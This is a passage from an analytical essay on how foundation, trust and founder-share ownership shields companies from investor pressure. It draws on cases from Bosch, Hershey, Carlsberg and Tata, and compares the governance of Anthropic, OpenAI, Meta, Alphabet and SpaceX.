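A falling share price could not have forced Bosch to make these job cuts, and the charitable foundation that owns most of the company could not have insisted on them because it has no votes. The cuts also fit Draheim and Franke's finding that foundation ownership seldom protects German jobs when sales fall.

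Managers can still put themselves under short-term pressure. Bosch had set itself a target operating margin of 7%, about twice what it earned in 2024. Such a target may help a company pay for new technology, or it may lead managers to cut work that would have been profitable later. Bosch's ownership rules out shareholder pressure as an explanation for the job cuts, but it doesn't show whether the cuts were wise.

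### Surrender or sound response?

A decision made under pressure can still be right. Suppose a company's capital costs 8% a year, and a fall in its share price frightens the managers into closing two research projects, one that would have returned 12% a year and one that would have returned 5%. Closing the first would hurt the company, but closing the second would help it. Judging the cuts at Novo Nordisk and Bosch requires knowing what the lost work was likely to earn, which companies seldom publish.

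Novo Nordisk had a real commercial problem. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk*, a note by its analysts, attributes the fall in the share price to disappointing research results and competition from the American company Eli Lilly. Novo Nordisk's *Financial report for the period 1 January 2025 to 30 September 2025* (2025) still shows sales growth of 15% at constant exchange rates, but a year later the company was forecasting almost none. The share price fell before the problem showed in the accounts, which supports Hansmann and Thomsen's argument that a foundation can learn from the stock market without having to do what investors want.

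Nordic Life Science's *Lars Rebien Sørensen joins the board of directors of Novo Nordisk* quotes Sørensen, speaking for the foundation, citing the fall in the share price as a reason for wanting to be closer to the board's discussions. A foundation that never intends to sell control loses little from a low share price alone. If the foundation reacted to the price itself rather than to what the fall indicated about the business, it passed on the pressure it was supposed to absorb.

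Knowing where the cuts fell would help to separate these explanations. If Novo Nordisk mainly removed layers of administration it had added during years of rapid growth, the cuts probably did it little harm. If it dropped early research while keeping products close to launch, short-term pressure is a more likely cause. The company said that the cuts would reach all areas, including head office, but it promised to reinvest in marketing as well as research. Novo Nordisk's *2025 at a glance* also lists the purchase of Akero Therapeutics, whose liver drug was already in late-stage trials. The purchase is a real investment, but it should pay off much sooner than early research.

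If unlisted drug companies facing the same competitors made cuts similar to Novo Nordisk's, the stock market probably wasn't the main cause. Records of the projects that managers considered and the returns they required would be even more useful. If Novo Nordisk raised its required return after its share price fell, while its cost of capital stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of short-termism.

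The evidence so far favours competition as the explanation at both companies, and this is more certain at Bosch, where managers had no share price to react to. Novo Nordisk's foundation clearly did not shield its managers from pressure. Whether it gave them enough time will depend largely on the drugs the company launches in the 2030s.

### Pressure from owners and from everyone else

Owners can press a company because they can replace its managers or sell it, and a secure majority of the votes takes that power away from outside shareholders. Rivals, customers and funders can still apply pressure by withholding something the organisation needs. A hospital can turn down a payment, a law school can ignore a ranking and a drug company can refuse to match a competitor's price, but each then has to bear the loss. An insulated owner may be willing to bear it for longer than other shareholders would,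 but only while the company has money to spare. If holding out costs a company 150 million a year and it can spare 600 million, it has four years, however secure its owner's votes are.

An owner with control can change internal targets without asking outside shareholders, as Zuckerberg did in 2018 when he gave Facebook's product managers a new goal. But large organisations need some way to judge thousands of daily decisions, so they usually end up using a number to stand for the goal. Protection from shareholders then helps only if the person in control is willing to listen when staff report that the number no longer reflects the goal.

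## How are ownership protections weakened or undone?

An owner can lose control even if it has used it well. It may sell its stake, or the company may need so much money that it sells new shares to others, which reduces the owner's percentage (dilution). The owner may change the charter that obliged it to keep control. Its trustees may quarrel or start serving the wrong people. A government may intervene, or the company may fail. With a sunset clause, investors know in advance when a founder's extra votes will end, but most of these other events come without warning, and one often leads to another.

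### Hershey and the sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave control of his company to a trust that supports a school for disadvantaged children. In 2002 the trust held 77% of the votes and 31% of the common stock, according to Convenience Store News' *Pennsylvania Looks to Block Hershey Sale*. That July its trustees announced they would sell the stake and spread the money across other investments. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company, according to Fortune (2016).

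The trustees had a sound financial reason. Even in 2016, the company made up more than two thirds of the trust's investments, so a 30% fall in its share price would have cut the school's endowment by at least 20%.

The pupils, the company's staff and the town had no vote, so none of them could stop the trustees from selling. But Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, could take the trustees to court. He argued that a sale could cost jobs and tax revenue around Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. On 23 August he asked the county's Orphans' Court, which handles trusts, to block the sale. GlobeSt (2002) reports that he had already announced a bill to make trustees consider the community before selling. The trust's lawyer told a court that Fisher's move was unprecedented and intruded on the trustees' lawful powers, according to Fox News.

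The Orphans' Court halted the Hershey Trust's sale, and a higher court upheld the order. The trustees then settled and voted against selling, Komoroski recounts in a law journal. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Slams Hershey Trust*, the judge later ended the injunction because there was no longer a sale to block, but ordered the trust to give the attorney general prompt written notice of any future plan to sell its controlling stake.

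Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimate from the share price that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. The trust's part of the loss was about $850 million, roughly in line with its 31% of the stock. Klick and Sitkoff think the attorney general hurt the needy children whom the trust exists to help.

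A takeover premium shows what a buyer would pay for control, but it is weaker evidence that the old owner ran the company badly. Part of the premium might have come from closing factories in Hershey, and the share price does not reflect what the town would have lost. But the trust's purpose was to support the school, and the intervention probably harmed the school, assuming the trustees would have invested the proceeds well.

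The protection was still in place in 2016, when Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion bid from the food company Mondelez. The trust then held 81% of the votes. But Fortune judged the defences weaker than before, because the trust was under investigation and the then attorney general was involved in a controversy. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had a say in OpenAI's restructuring.

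### The Observer and the limits of a purpose

The Scott Trust owns the British newspaper *The Guardian* and exists to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence forever. In December 2024 it agreed to sell *The Observer*, a Sunday paper the Guardian's owners had bought in 1993, to Tortoise Media, a young news company. Journalists at both papers went on strike, but they had no vote on the sale. Only the trust's board could have refused it, and the board approved it. The sale went through in April 2025, and the trust took a 9% stake in Tortoise.

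The Scott Trust's stated purpose covers only *The Guardian*, so selling *The Observer* did not breach it. The sale lets *The Guardian* concentrate its money on itself, while *The Observer* has lost the backing of an endowment of more than £1 billion. A foundation that owns several businesses protects only those its charter requires it to keep, and staff at the others may not realise this until a buyer appears.

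### Two foundations that needed capital

Banca Monte dei Paschi di Siena, founded in 1472, belonged mainly to a foundation that paid for culture, research and welfare in the city. Local governments appointed most of the foundation's governing body. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, the bank agreed to buy a rival, Antonveneta, for about 9 billion euros. The bank then had to raise capital repeatedly.

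An owner with half of a company must buy half of any new shares to keep its stake. The Monte dei Paschi di Siena foundation had put most of its wealth into the bank of the same name, and in 2011 it borrowed to buy new shares. When the share price fell further, it had to sell shares to repay its lenders. By 2014 it held about 2.5% of the bank, and its endowment had shrunk from billions of euros to a few hundred million. The Italian state rescued the bank in 2017 and became its majority owner.

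The foundation's governing body could have accepted a smaller stake. If the bank had sold new shares equal to a fifth of the enlarged company and the foundation had bought none, its stake would have fallen from 50% to 40%, which would still have given it great influence. The Italian treasury, which supervises such foundations, could also have refused to let it borrow. Flexibility did harm here because it let the foundation borrow to defend its control, which put its charitable purpose at risk.

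The Carlsberg Foundation solved a similar problem by changing its charter, which had required it to own at least 51% of the brewery's capital. Whenever the brewery raised a large sum by selling shares, the foundation had to put up more than half of the money. In 2007 it lowered the minimum to a quarter of the capital but kept a requirement to hold 51% of the votes. This was possible because its A shares carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public mostly owns. By the earlier formula for ten-vote shares, a holder with a quarter of the capital, all in such shares, has 77% of the votes.

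The following year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner to pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle, which it bought jointly with Heineken. The foundation ended up with about 30% of the capital and roughly three quarters of the votes. Either the foundation's own board or the Danish authorities, whose consent was required, could have rejected the change to the charter.

The new rule let the company grow without ending the foundation's control, but the foundation now bore about 30 of every 100 kroner lost to a bad decision, instead of at least 51. The main gain from the deal was full control of the business behind Baltika, Russia's largest brewer. The Russian state seized control of Baltika in 2023, and Carlsberg sold it the next year. Few people in 2007 could have foreseen that, so it is weak evidence about whether the foundation was right to change its charter. But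 the old rule would have made such a large bet much harder to finance.

### Tata and the trustees who fell out

A controlling owner can also lose control of a company without selling any shares. The Tata Trusts, a group of Indian charities, hold about 66% of Tata Sons, the unlisted company at the top of the Tata group. They appoint a third of its directors, who hold vetoes over key decisions, according to Gulf Times' *Noel Tata emerges as power broker in group's succession, listing decisions* (2026). These rights work well when the trustees agree.

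Rediff's *Inside The Tata Trusts Showdown* (2025) reports that the trustees of the Tata Trusts had always decided unanimously until 11 September 2025. That day they voted 4–2 against keeping a fellow trustee, Vijay Singh, on the board of Tata Sons. In October two senior ministers told the Tata group's leaders to restore stability, according to the Free Press Journal. Later that month the trusts' chairman, Noel Tata, and two allies blocked the reappointment of Mehli Mistry, who had led the revolt. The Hitavada's *Mehli Mistry voted out from Tata Trust* (2025) reports that the other three trustees supported Mistry.

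The government's influence grew in 2026. India's central bank classes Tata Sons as a large finance company, and companies in that class must list their shares. Tata Sons applied in March 2024 to give up its registration, but the central bank refused in September 2026, so the company must list, according to The Pioneer's *After mandating Tata Sons to list, RBI files a caveat* (2026). Trustees of the Sir Dorabji Tata Trust dispute that, saying the bank only asked for a lawful way to stay unlisted, according to Business Standard's *RBI told Tata Sons to find lawful course, not to list* (2026). The Shapoorji Pallonji Group, which owns about 18% of Tata Sons and wants to turn its stake into cash, favours a listing.

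On 17 September the board of Tata Sons voted to give its chairman, N Chandrasekaran, another five years. Of Tata Trusts' two nominees on the board, Venu Srinivasan voted for the reappointment and Noel Tata voted against it, and the acting chair used a casting vote. Tata Sons' articles require a majority of the trusts' nominees to support major decisions. The trusts argue that a majority of two is two, so either nominee can block a decision and a casting vote cannot override the refusal. The New Indian Express' *Tata Trusts move Bombay HC against Chandrasekaran's reappointment* (2026) reports that two of the trusts have sued Tata Sons and six directors.

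On 27 November the Bombay High Court refused to stop the next board meeting, but made the board's decisions there subject to the outcome of the case (Joshi, 2026, *No relief for Tata Trusts as Bombay High Court refuses to halt*). The next hearing is on 21 January 2027. Three days after the ruling, the board approved sending a listing plan to the central bank. Chandrasekaran cast the deciding vote and Noel Tata dissented (The New Indian Express, 2026, *Tata Sons board approves listing plan; rejects Noel Tata's reorganisation proposal*). The board also rejected Noel Tata's alternative, which directors feared would limit the company's ability to fund its businesses (Rana, 2026, *Tata Sons Board Backs RBI Listing Plan, Noel Tata Dissents*).

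An owner with two thirds of the shares can normally replace a board that defies it. But Joshi notes that an order from the charity regulator has stalled the trusts' joint representation at the annual meeting. The trustees are also fighting among themselves. Srinivasan has asked the same regulator for an inquiry, according to The New Indian Express' *Tata Sons boardroom feud spills into Tata Trusts* (2026). Darius Khambata, who drafted the trusts' 2025 resolution against listing, declined reappointment at two trusts in November. He would have needed the other trustees' consent and thought that seeking it could compromise his independence, according to Singh's *Khambata declines reappointment to two Tata Trusts as trustee* (2026).

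A state law in force since September 2025 makes such departures more likely. Where a trust's deed sets no term of office, all the trustees must agree to reappoint a colleague. If each of five colleagues has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the candidate has a 59% chance of staying. The unanimity rule keeps a bare majority from packing the board with allies, but it also lets any one trustee force out another. Mistry is using the law to challenge reappointments at a smaller Tata trust, and says that two of its trustees don't meet the religious and residence requirements in its 1923 deed. The New Indian Express' *Mistry questions eligibility of Tata trustees* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the regulator will hear this challenge and his objections to his own removal on 11 January 2027.

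A listing would not by itself end the trusts' control. If Tata Sons sold new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the trusts' stake would fall from 66% to about 63%. But Khambata called a listing "existential" for the trusts, and experts cited by The Pioneer expect that investors' demands for returns would make long-term bets difficult. They also expect more openness about how the group uses its money, which might be welcome. Noel Tata himself has complained about losses at Air India and the group's digital business. The trustees could have blocked the board's decisions if they had been united, though probably not the central bank's.

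### Legal locks

Legal locks differ in who has to agree before the people in control can sell the company or change its rules.

| Lock | Who must agree to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Danish enterprise foundation | The foundation's board and a public authority | The authority may approve a change that proves unwise |
| US charitable trust | The trustees, and a court if the attorney general objects | Protection depends partly on an elected official |
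| Veto share | The voting shareholders and the veto holder | The veto holder may change its mind or stop paying attention |
| Proposed European enterprise foundation | The foundation's board and a court or public authority | It applies only where a country adopts it |
| Proposed German company form | Nobody can release the assets to the members | A mistake in the design is hard to correct |

Under Danish law, a foundation's board can change the charter only with the consent of a public authority. It also needs consent for extraordinary transactions that could endanger the foundation's purpose. The authority can therefore object to such a sale before it happens, without a rush to court like the one over the proposed sale of Hershey.

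Steward ownership is meant to provide a similar lock without a foundation owning the whole company. People close to the business, called stewards, hold the votes but may not sell them for personal gain, and the profits serve the company's purpose. Shareholders with a large enough majority could ordinarily delete these rules from the articles and sell the company. To prevent this, the company gives an outside body a veto share, typically with about 1% of the votes, which lets it block a sale or a change to the protected rules. The German search engine Ecosia gave such a share to the Purpose Foundation in 2018. The veto holder can't run the company or demand dividends, so it has little to gain from interfering but also little reason to monitor the company closely.

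The European model law described earlier would let a foundation change its charter if circumstances have changed significantly and a court or public authority approves. Founders could keep limited veto or amendment rights for a set period. Foundations whose core purpose is to own a particular business would face stricter conditions before selling it. Those conditions would not have covered a trust like Hershey's, whose core purpose is to support a school. Supervisors who check only legality would also be unable to settle a dispute like the one at Tata, unless the charter included a way to break a deadlock.

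The text of the model law is finished, but it is not EU legislation. *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026), an article published in March by Philea, an association of European foundations, describes it as optional, so each country may adopt all of it, parts of it or nothing. Anne Sanders helped write both the model law and the article, yet the article describes such foundations as likely to remain rare.

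Sanders also helped draft the German proposal for a type of company with permanently locked assets. Members would control the company but could not take out its profits or its accumulated value. Someone who put in 50,000 euros and left when the company was worth 10 million would get back 50,000. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2025 promised this company form in their coalition agreement, but creating it requires an act of parliament. Associations of family businesses oppose it, partly because they think existing foundations already meet the need.

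The German form would be the hardest of these locks to undo, because its members would gain nothing from a sale. It would also make growth harder to finance, because investors could lend the company money or accept a limited return but could not buy a share of its future value. A company that needed more money to grow than its profits provided would have no equivalent of Carlsberg's B shares and might have to rely on debt, as the foundation in Siena did.

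## How are AI developers insulated from their investors?

Developing the largest AI models takes more money than a company with permanently locked assets could raise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 and raised about $117 billion after fees. It had also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Investors who supply this money expect a share of the profits. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offer investors that share but give most of the control to someone else. At their rivals Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, founders with extra votes keep control.

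### A duty that few can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, US for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against other interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must consider shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose written into its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

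Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Customers and the general public cannot bring such a case, even if the directors ignore their interests.

Listing has therefore made the duty much easier to enforce at Anthropic. Before the listing, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $30 billion. At the closing price on 20 November, a shareholder needs only about 22,500 shares to sue. OpenAI has no listed shares, so a plaintiff there still needs 2%.

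A plaintiff would also struggle to win. Directors meet their duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest and reach a decision that a sensible person could approve. The law therefore protects directors who put the public first but rarely forces them to do so. If a new model would earn 3 billion in its first three months, the directors could delay it by three months for extra tests or release it on time with fewer, and a court would probably accept either choice.

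Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* similarly concludes that the company's legal form lets directors balance public interests against profit, but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders or give them a reason to act for the public.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. Since 2020, Delaware has let a simple majority of shareholder votes end it once the board proposes this, unless the charter requires more. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was a benefit corporation under Nevada law until it dropped the status in 2024.

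### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic splits profits and votes among five classes of share, and the public can buy only one of them.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
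| F | A company formed by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Classes F and T each have one share.

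The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many other shares exist. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares to pay for new data centres, each Class A share would lose half its voting weight, but the founders' share of the vote would not change. This lets the founders issue shares to fund growth without the usual loss of control.

The seven founders are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah, the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. They vote the share by majority, so any four of them can control it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not part of the arrangement. Dario Amodei has additional votes because two charities have irrevocably given him the right to vote their Anthropic shares (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on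 Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The founders' share of the votes is already much larger than their share of the profits. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares in October, and a separate holding of 846.8 million shares was about 5% of the company. The seven founders together were therefore entitled to roughly a tenth of the profits, and the four needed for a majority were entitled to less than 6%.

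The gap between founders' control and their ownership could become much wider. With ordinary ten-vote shares, founders lose their majority once their share of the profits falls below about 9%. Anthropic's founders can each give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them with about 2%.

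Giving away the shares could make the founders either more or less careful. A founder who keeps less of the profit has less reason to pursue it in ways that harm the public, as in the theory of nonprofit ownership, but also loses less from an expensive mistake. At the closing price on 20 November, even 2% of one founder's shares would be worth over $400 million, so all of them would still care about the share price.

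### When the founders disagree or leave

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose six founders remain and split three to three over a shareholder proposal that 70% of the Class A votes support. Then 70% of the Class F votes also go in favour, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. A deadlock among the founders lets the Class A shareholders decide, including any who want quick results.

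A founder can lose their place in the group by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report on the draft filing. The Class F share expires if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to the Reuters report, founders' successors also count towards this minimum, so the arrangement could outlast the founders.

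This is a sunset clause tied to an event rather than a date, which avoids founders rushing projects before a deadline. But three founders who are happy in their jobs could keep control for decades, even if their judgement grew worse, and shareholders would have no vote on whether to extend that control.

KSL reports that Anthropic's board will become staggered after the Class F share expires. Staggered boards seemed to help young, research-intensive companies in Massachusetts. At Anthropic, though, a hostile buyer could win at most three of the seven seats as long as the trust elected the other four, so the staggered board would matter most if the trust had also lost its power.

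### What the trust can do

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed in 2023, is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who can override investors to protect its stated purpose. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but Delaware law also allows trusts that serve a purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trustees would at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money.

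The trust now has the right to elect and remove four of seven directors. It currently has four of a possible five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former US central bank chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote, much as most Danish foundation boards choose their own members. They serve one-year terms, and their colleagues can reappoint them without limit. Zinner adds that they must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require independent directors on it, but they exempt a company if one holder controls a majority of its board, as the trust does at Anthropic.

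Unlike an enterprise foundation, Anthropic's trust has no claim on the company's profits. A foundation can use its dividends to support its company through a bad period or to buy new shares. Anthropic's trustees cannot rescue the company financially, but they also do not depend on its profits to fund other work.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy either. They can advise the company and choose its directors, but they cannot stop a product themselves. If they considered a new model too dangerous to release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them to change the decision.

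A decision about whether to release a dangerous model might not reach Anthropic's board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor, as saying he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus that management must defer to the board on this.

As the LessWrong writer loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The trust's directors could then try to stop those actions.

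The trust's board majority, four seats out of seven, is also less solid than it looks, because the trust needs an additional approval to fill one of those seats. When loops described the board in early October 2026, one trust seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had therefore lost its majority, since the board had three trust directors and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

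### Who can override the trust?

Accounts differ on who can change or dissolve the trust, partly because Anthropic has changed the rules. The original design let a large majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose over time. Longterm Wiki, summarising an earlier charter, describes two ways to do this from November 2025. One needed 85% of the votes, and the other depended on the founders' voting stock, with a threshold of 75%.

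Fortune (2026) still reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the arrangement. By October that power was no longer in the charter. According to loops, the charter let the company convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. He inferred that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust's own agreement, which was then secret.

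Anthropic published the trust agreement with its October filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is the most credible account of the present rules because it draws on the filing and is more recent than the 85% figure. It would also explain why Anthropic created a Class E share that has no claim on profits and votes only on limited matters.

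Public investors almost certainly cannot remove the trust on their own, because Class A holds only 49.9% of the general vote and the founders hold the other 50.1%. If the old 85% rule had survived and covered the general vote, the founders could have blocked removal. To remove the trust themselves, they would have needed another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to the company's managers and employees. That protects the trust from impatient shareholders but leaves it more exposed to the managers it is supposed to oversee. For example, if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he could ask his fellow founders and the staff to overrule the trust.

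Many of the employees also own shares with a claim on profits, so the vote would affect their own savings. Rijo reports that an employee who leaves for a competitor loses the Class E stock. This keeps rivals' staff from voting, but it also takes the vote away from anyone who leaves for a rival because they think Anthropic has become careless.

Anthropic also does not assume that the trust's power will last forever. KSL reports, citing the filing, that the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share. They would then depend on that duty, which Anthropic had considered insufficient when it created the trust.

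### Money with conditions attached

An investor without votes can still influence a company through a contract. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in shares that carry no general vote. Google and six other technology companies also bought $26 billion of nonvoting stock in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

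Some of these companies have also promised Anthropic money with conditions attached. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, the amounts of which are blacked out in the public documents. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy shares as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. Broadcom, another chip company, will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash as rent for its equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, but 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period.

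When funding depends on a revenue target, managers are under clear pressure to meet that metric. A developer might need another 10 billion to finish a data centre and be able to get it only if sales reach a set level by December. Its managers would then have a reason to release a product in November rather than February, regardless of who elects the directors. The founder share and the trust offer no direct protection against this pressure.

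The listing has weakened suppliers' leverage over Anthropic for now. Google's purchase turned $10 billion of conditional funding into cash and left another $10 billion that Anthropic can still request. AMD's purchase did the same with $2.5 billion. The money Anthropic kept from the listing also exceeds the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. Zinner points out that suppliers may hold contractual rights without ever having used them to press Anthropic.

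### OpenAI before the restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a commercial subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped the profit each investor could earn. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the investors could not vote its members out. Formally, OpenAI was better insulated than most foundation-owned companies, because its directors did not answer to any shareholders.

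On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. An independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about AI safety.

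Microsoft and the employees had no votes, but they could withhold what OpenAI needed to keep operating. Hospitals and law schools face the same kind of pressure from funders and applicants. The employees' threat to leave worked quickly because skilled AI researchers can move together, and another company had offered them jobs. If the directors had refused to back down, they might have been left in control of a laboratory with few researchers.

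### OpenAI's foundation today

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit with valuable shares but without control of the business. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both officials can act when a charity gives up assets or power that it holds for the public.

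OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the corporation. The foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, so, like the Novo Nordisk Foundation, it controls its company with a minority of the capital. This power does not depend on the size of its stake. If the company sold new shares, the foundation would be entitled to less of the profits, but investors would not gain the right to choose directors.

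The attorneys general set several conditions for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. The foundation keeps its power over the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general also receive advance notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance.

The safety conditions are stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the mission against profit and can defend almost any reasonable balance. An OpenAI director who allowed an unsafe release because a delay would hurt revenue would break the agreement, and a public official who found out could object. But Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, says it is hard to judge how well such a company governs itself because it has to publish so little.

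The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Normally, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he chooses decides whether to release the model. Anthropic's trustees lack the committee's direct power, but to use it the committee has to overrule a decision management has already made.

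The foundation may also be less independent than its legal powers suggest, because many of its directors sit on the company's board. Among Danish foundation-owned companies, those with heavy overlap of this kind tended to have lower profits. The overlap could also weaken safety oversight, since a director who helped approve a model's launch may find it awkward to halt that launch as a member of the foundation's board. Aprill thinks the potential profits may also dazzle the directors.

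OpenAI has partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, the foundation also appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued the company and its leaders, arguing that they had betrayed its charitable purpose. A verdict in May 2026 went against him, and the new structure remains in place. The two attorneys general still have the clearest power of any outsiders to enforce it.

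Voters elect both of them, so the protection depends partly on politics, as it does at Hershey. The company could also ask them to relax the conditions. Fortune reported in June 2026 that people expected OpenAI to list its shares, and quoted an observer who thought it might ask for changes if its structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. Investors cannot vote for directors, but such a request would bring back investor pressure through the negotiation over the rules.

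### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX also develop leading AI models, but no trust or foundation chooses their directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He can therefore elect the whole board and reject any shareholder proposal that needs a majority. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms. Activist shareholders had raised the issue at annual meetings for years but never had enough votes to make Zuckerberg act.

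Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has ten-vote, one-vote and nonvoting shares. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but together still hold just over half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other shareholders could decide the outcome, much as Class A shareholders would at Anthropic if its founders deadlocked.

Power is most concentrated at SpaceX, where Musk alone holds a large majority of the votes. He could sell many shares and still choose the entire board. He is also entitled to a large part of the profits, so he bears far more of the cost of a bad decision than Anthropic's founders do.

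These founders are well protected from impatient shareholders, but they are also free to abandon a long-term plan. Anthropic's founders need the cooperation of directors elected by the trust, unless someone overrides it, and OpenAI's managers answer to a foundation that two public officials monitor. The table shows who holds these powers in December 2026. Its entry on ending Anthropic's trust follows Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing.

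| Company | Who picks the directors | Who can remove them | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust picks four, with a further approval for one of them, and the founders' share decides the other three | The trust for its four, and the general vote, which the founders control, for the others | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust; the founders' share expires 90 days after fewer than three remain |
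| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation | The foundation's board, if the attorneys general of Delaware and California agree to change the conditions |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his majority of the votes | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, by giving up or selling enough shares |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Either of them, by selling enough shares to end their joint majority |
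| SpaceX | Musk, through his majority of the votes | Musk | Musk, by giving up or selling enough shares |

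## What does the record of other companies suggest for AI developers?

Evidence from ordinary companies applies only in part to Anthropic and OpenAI. Most companies in the studies of foundation ownership were old and profitable, and their owners wanted them to prosper. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on huge sums of outside money, and the people who control them may one day have to stop them from selling a profitable product.

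### Young companies with large bills

Foundation-owned companies tend to borrow little and pay for much of their growth out of past profits. Anthropic cannot do that. According to Mowshowitz, it had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which gives an adjusted operating profit of a little under $2 billion. At that quarter's rate of revenue, it would need all its revenue for more than 13 years to cover the roughly $900 billion it has committed to spend. Mowshowitz's own count in October, which covered only computing, was about $800 billion.

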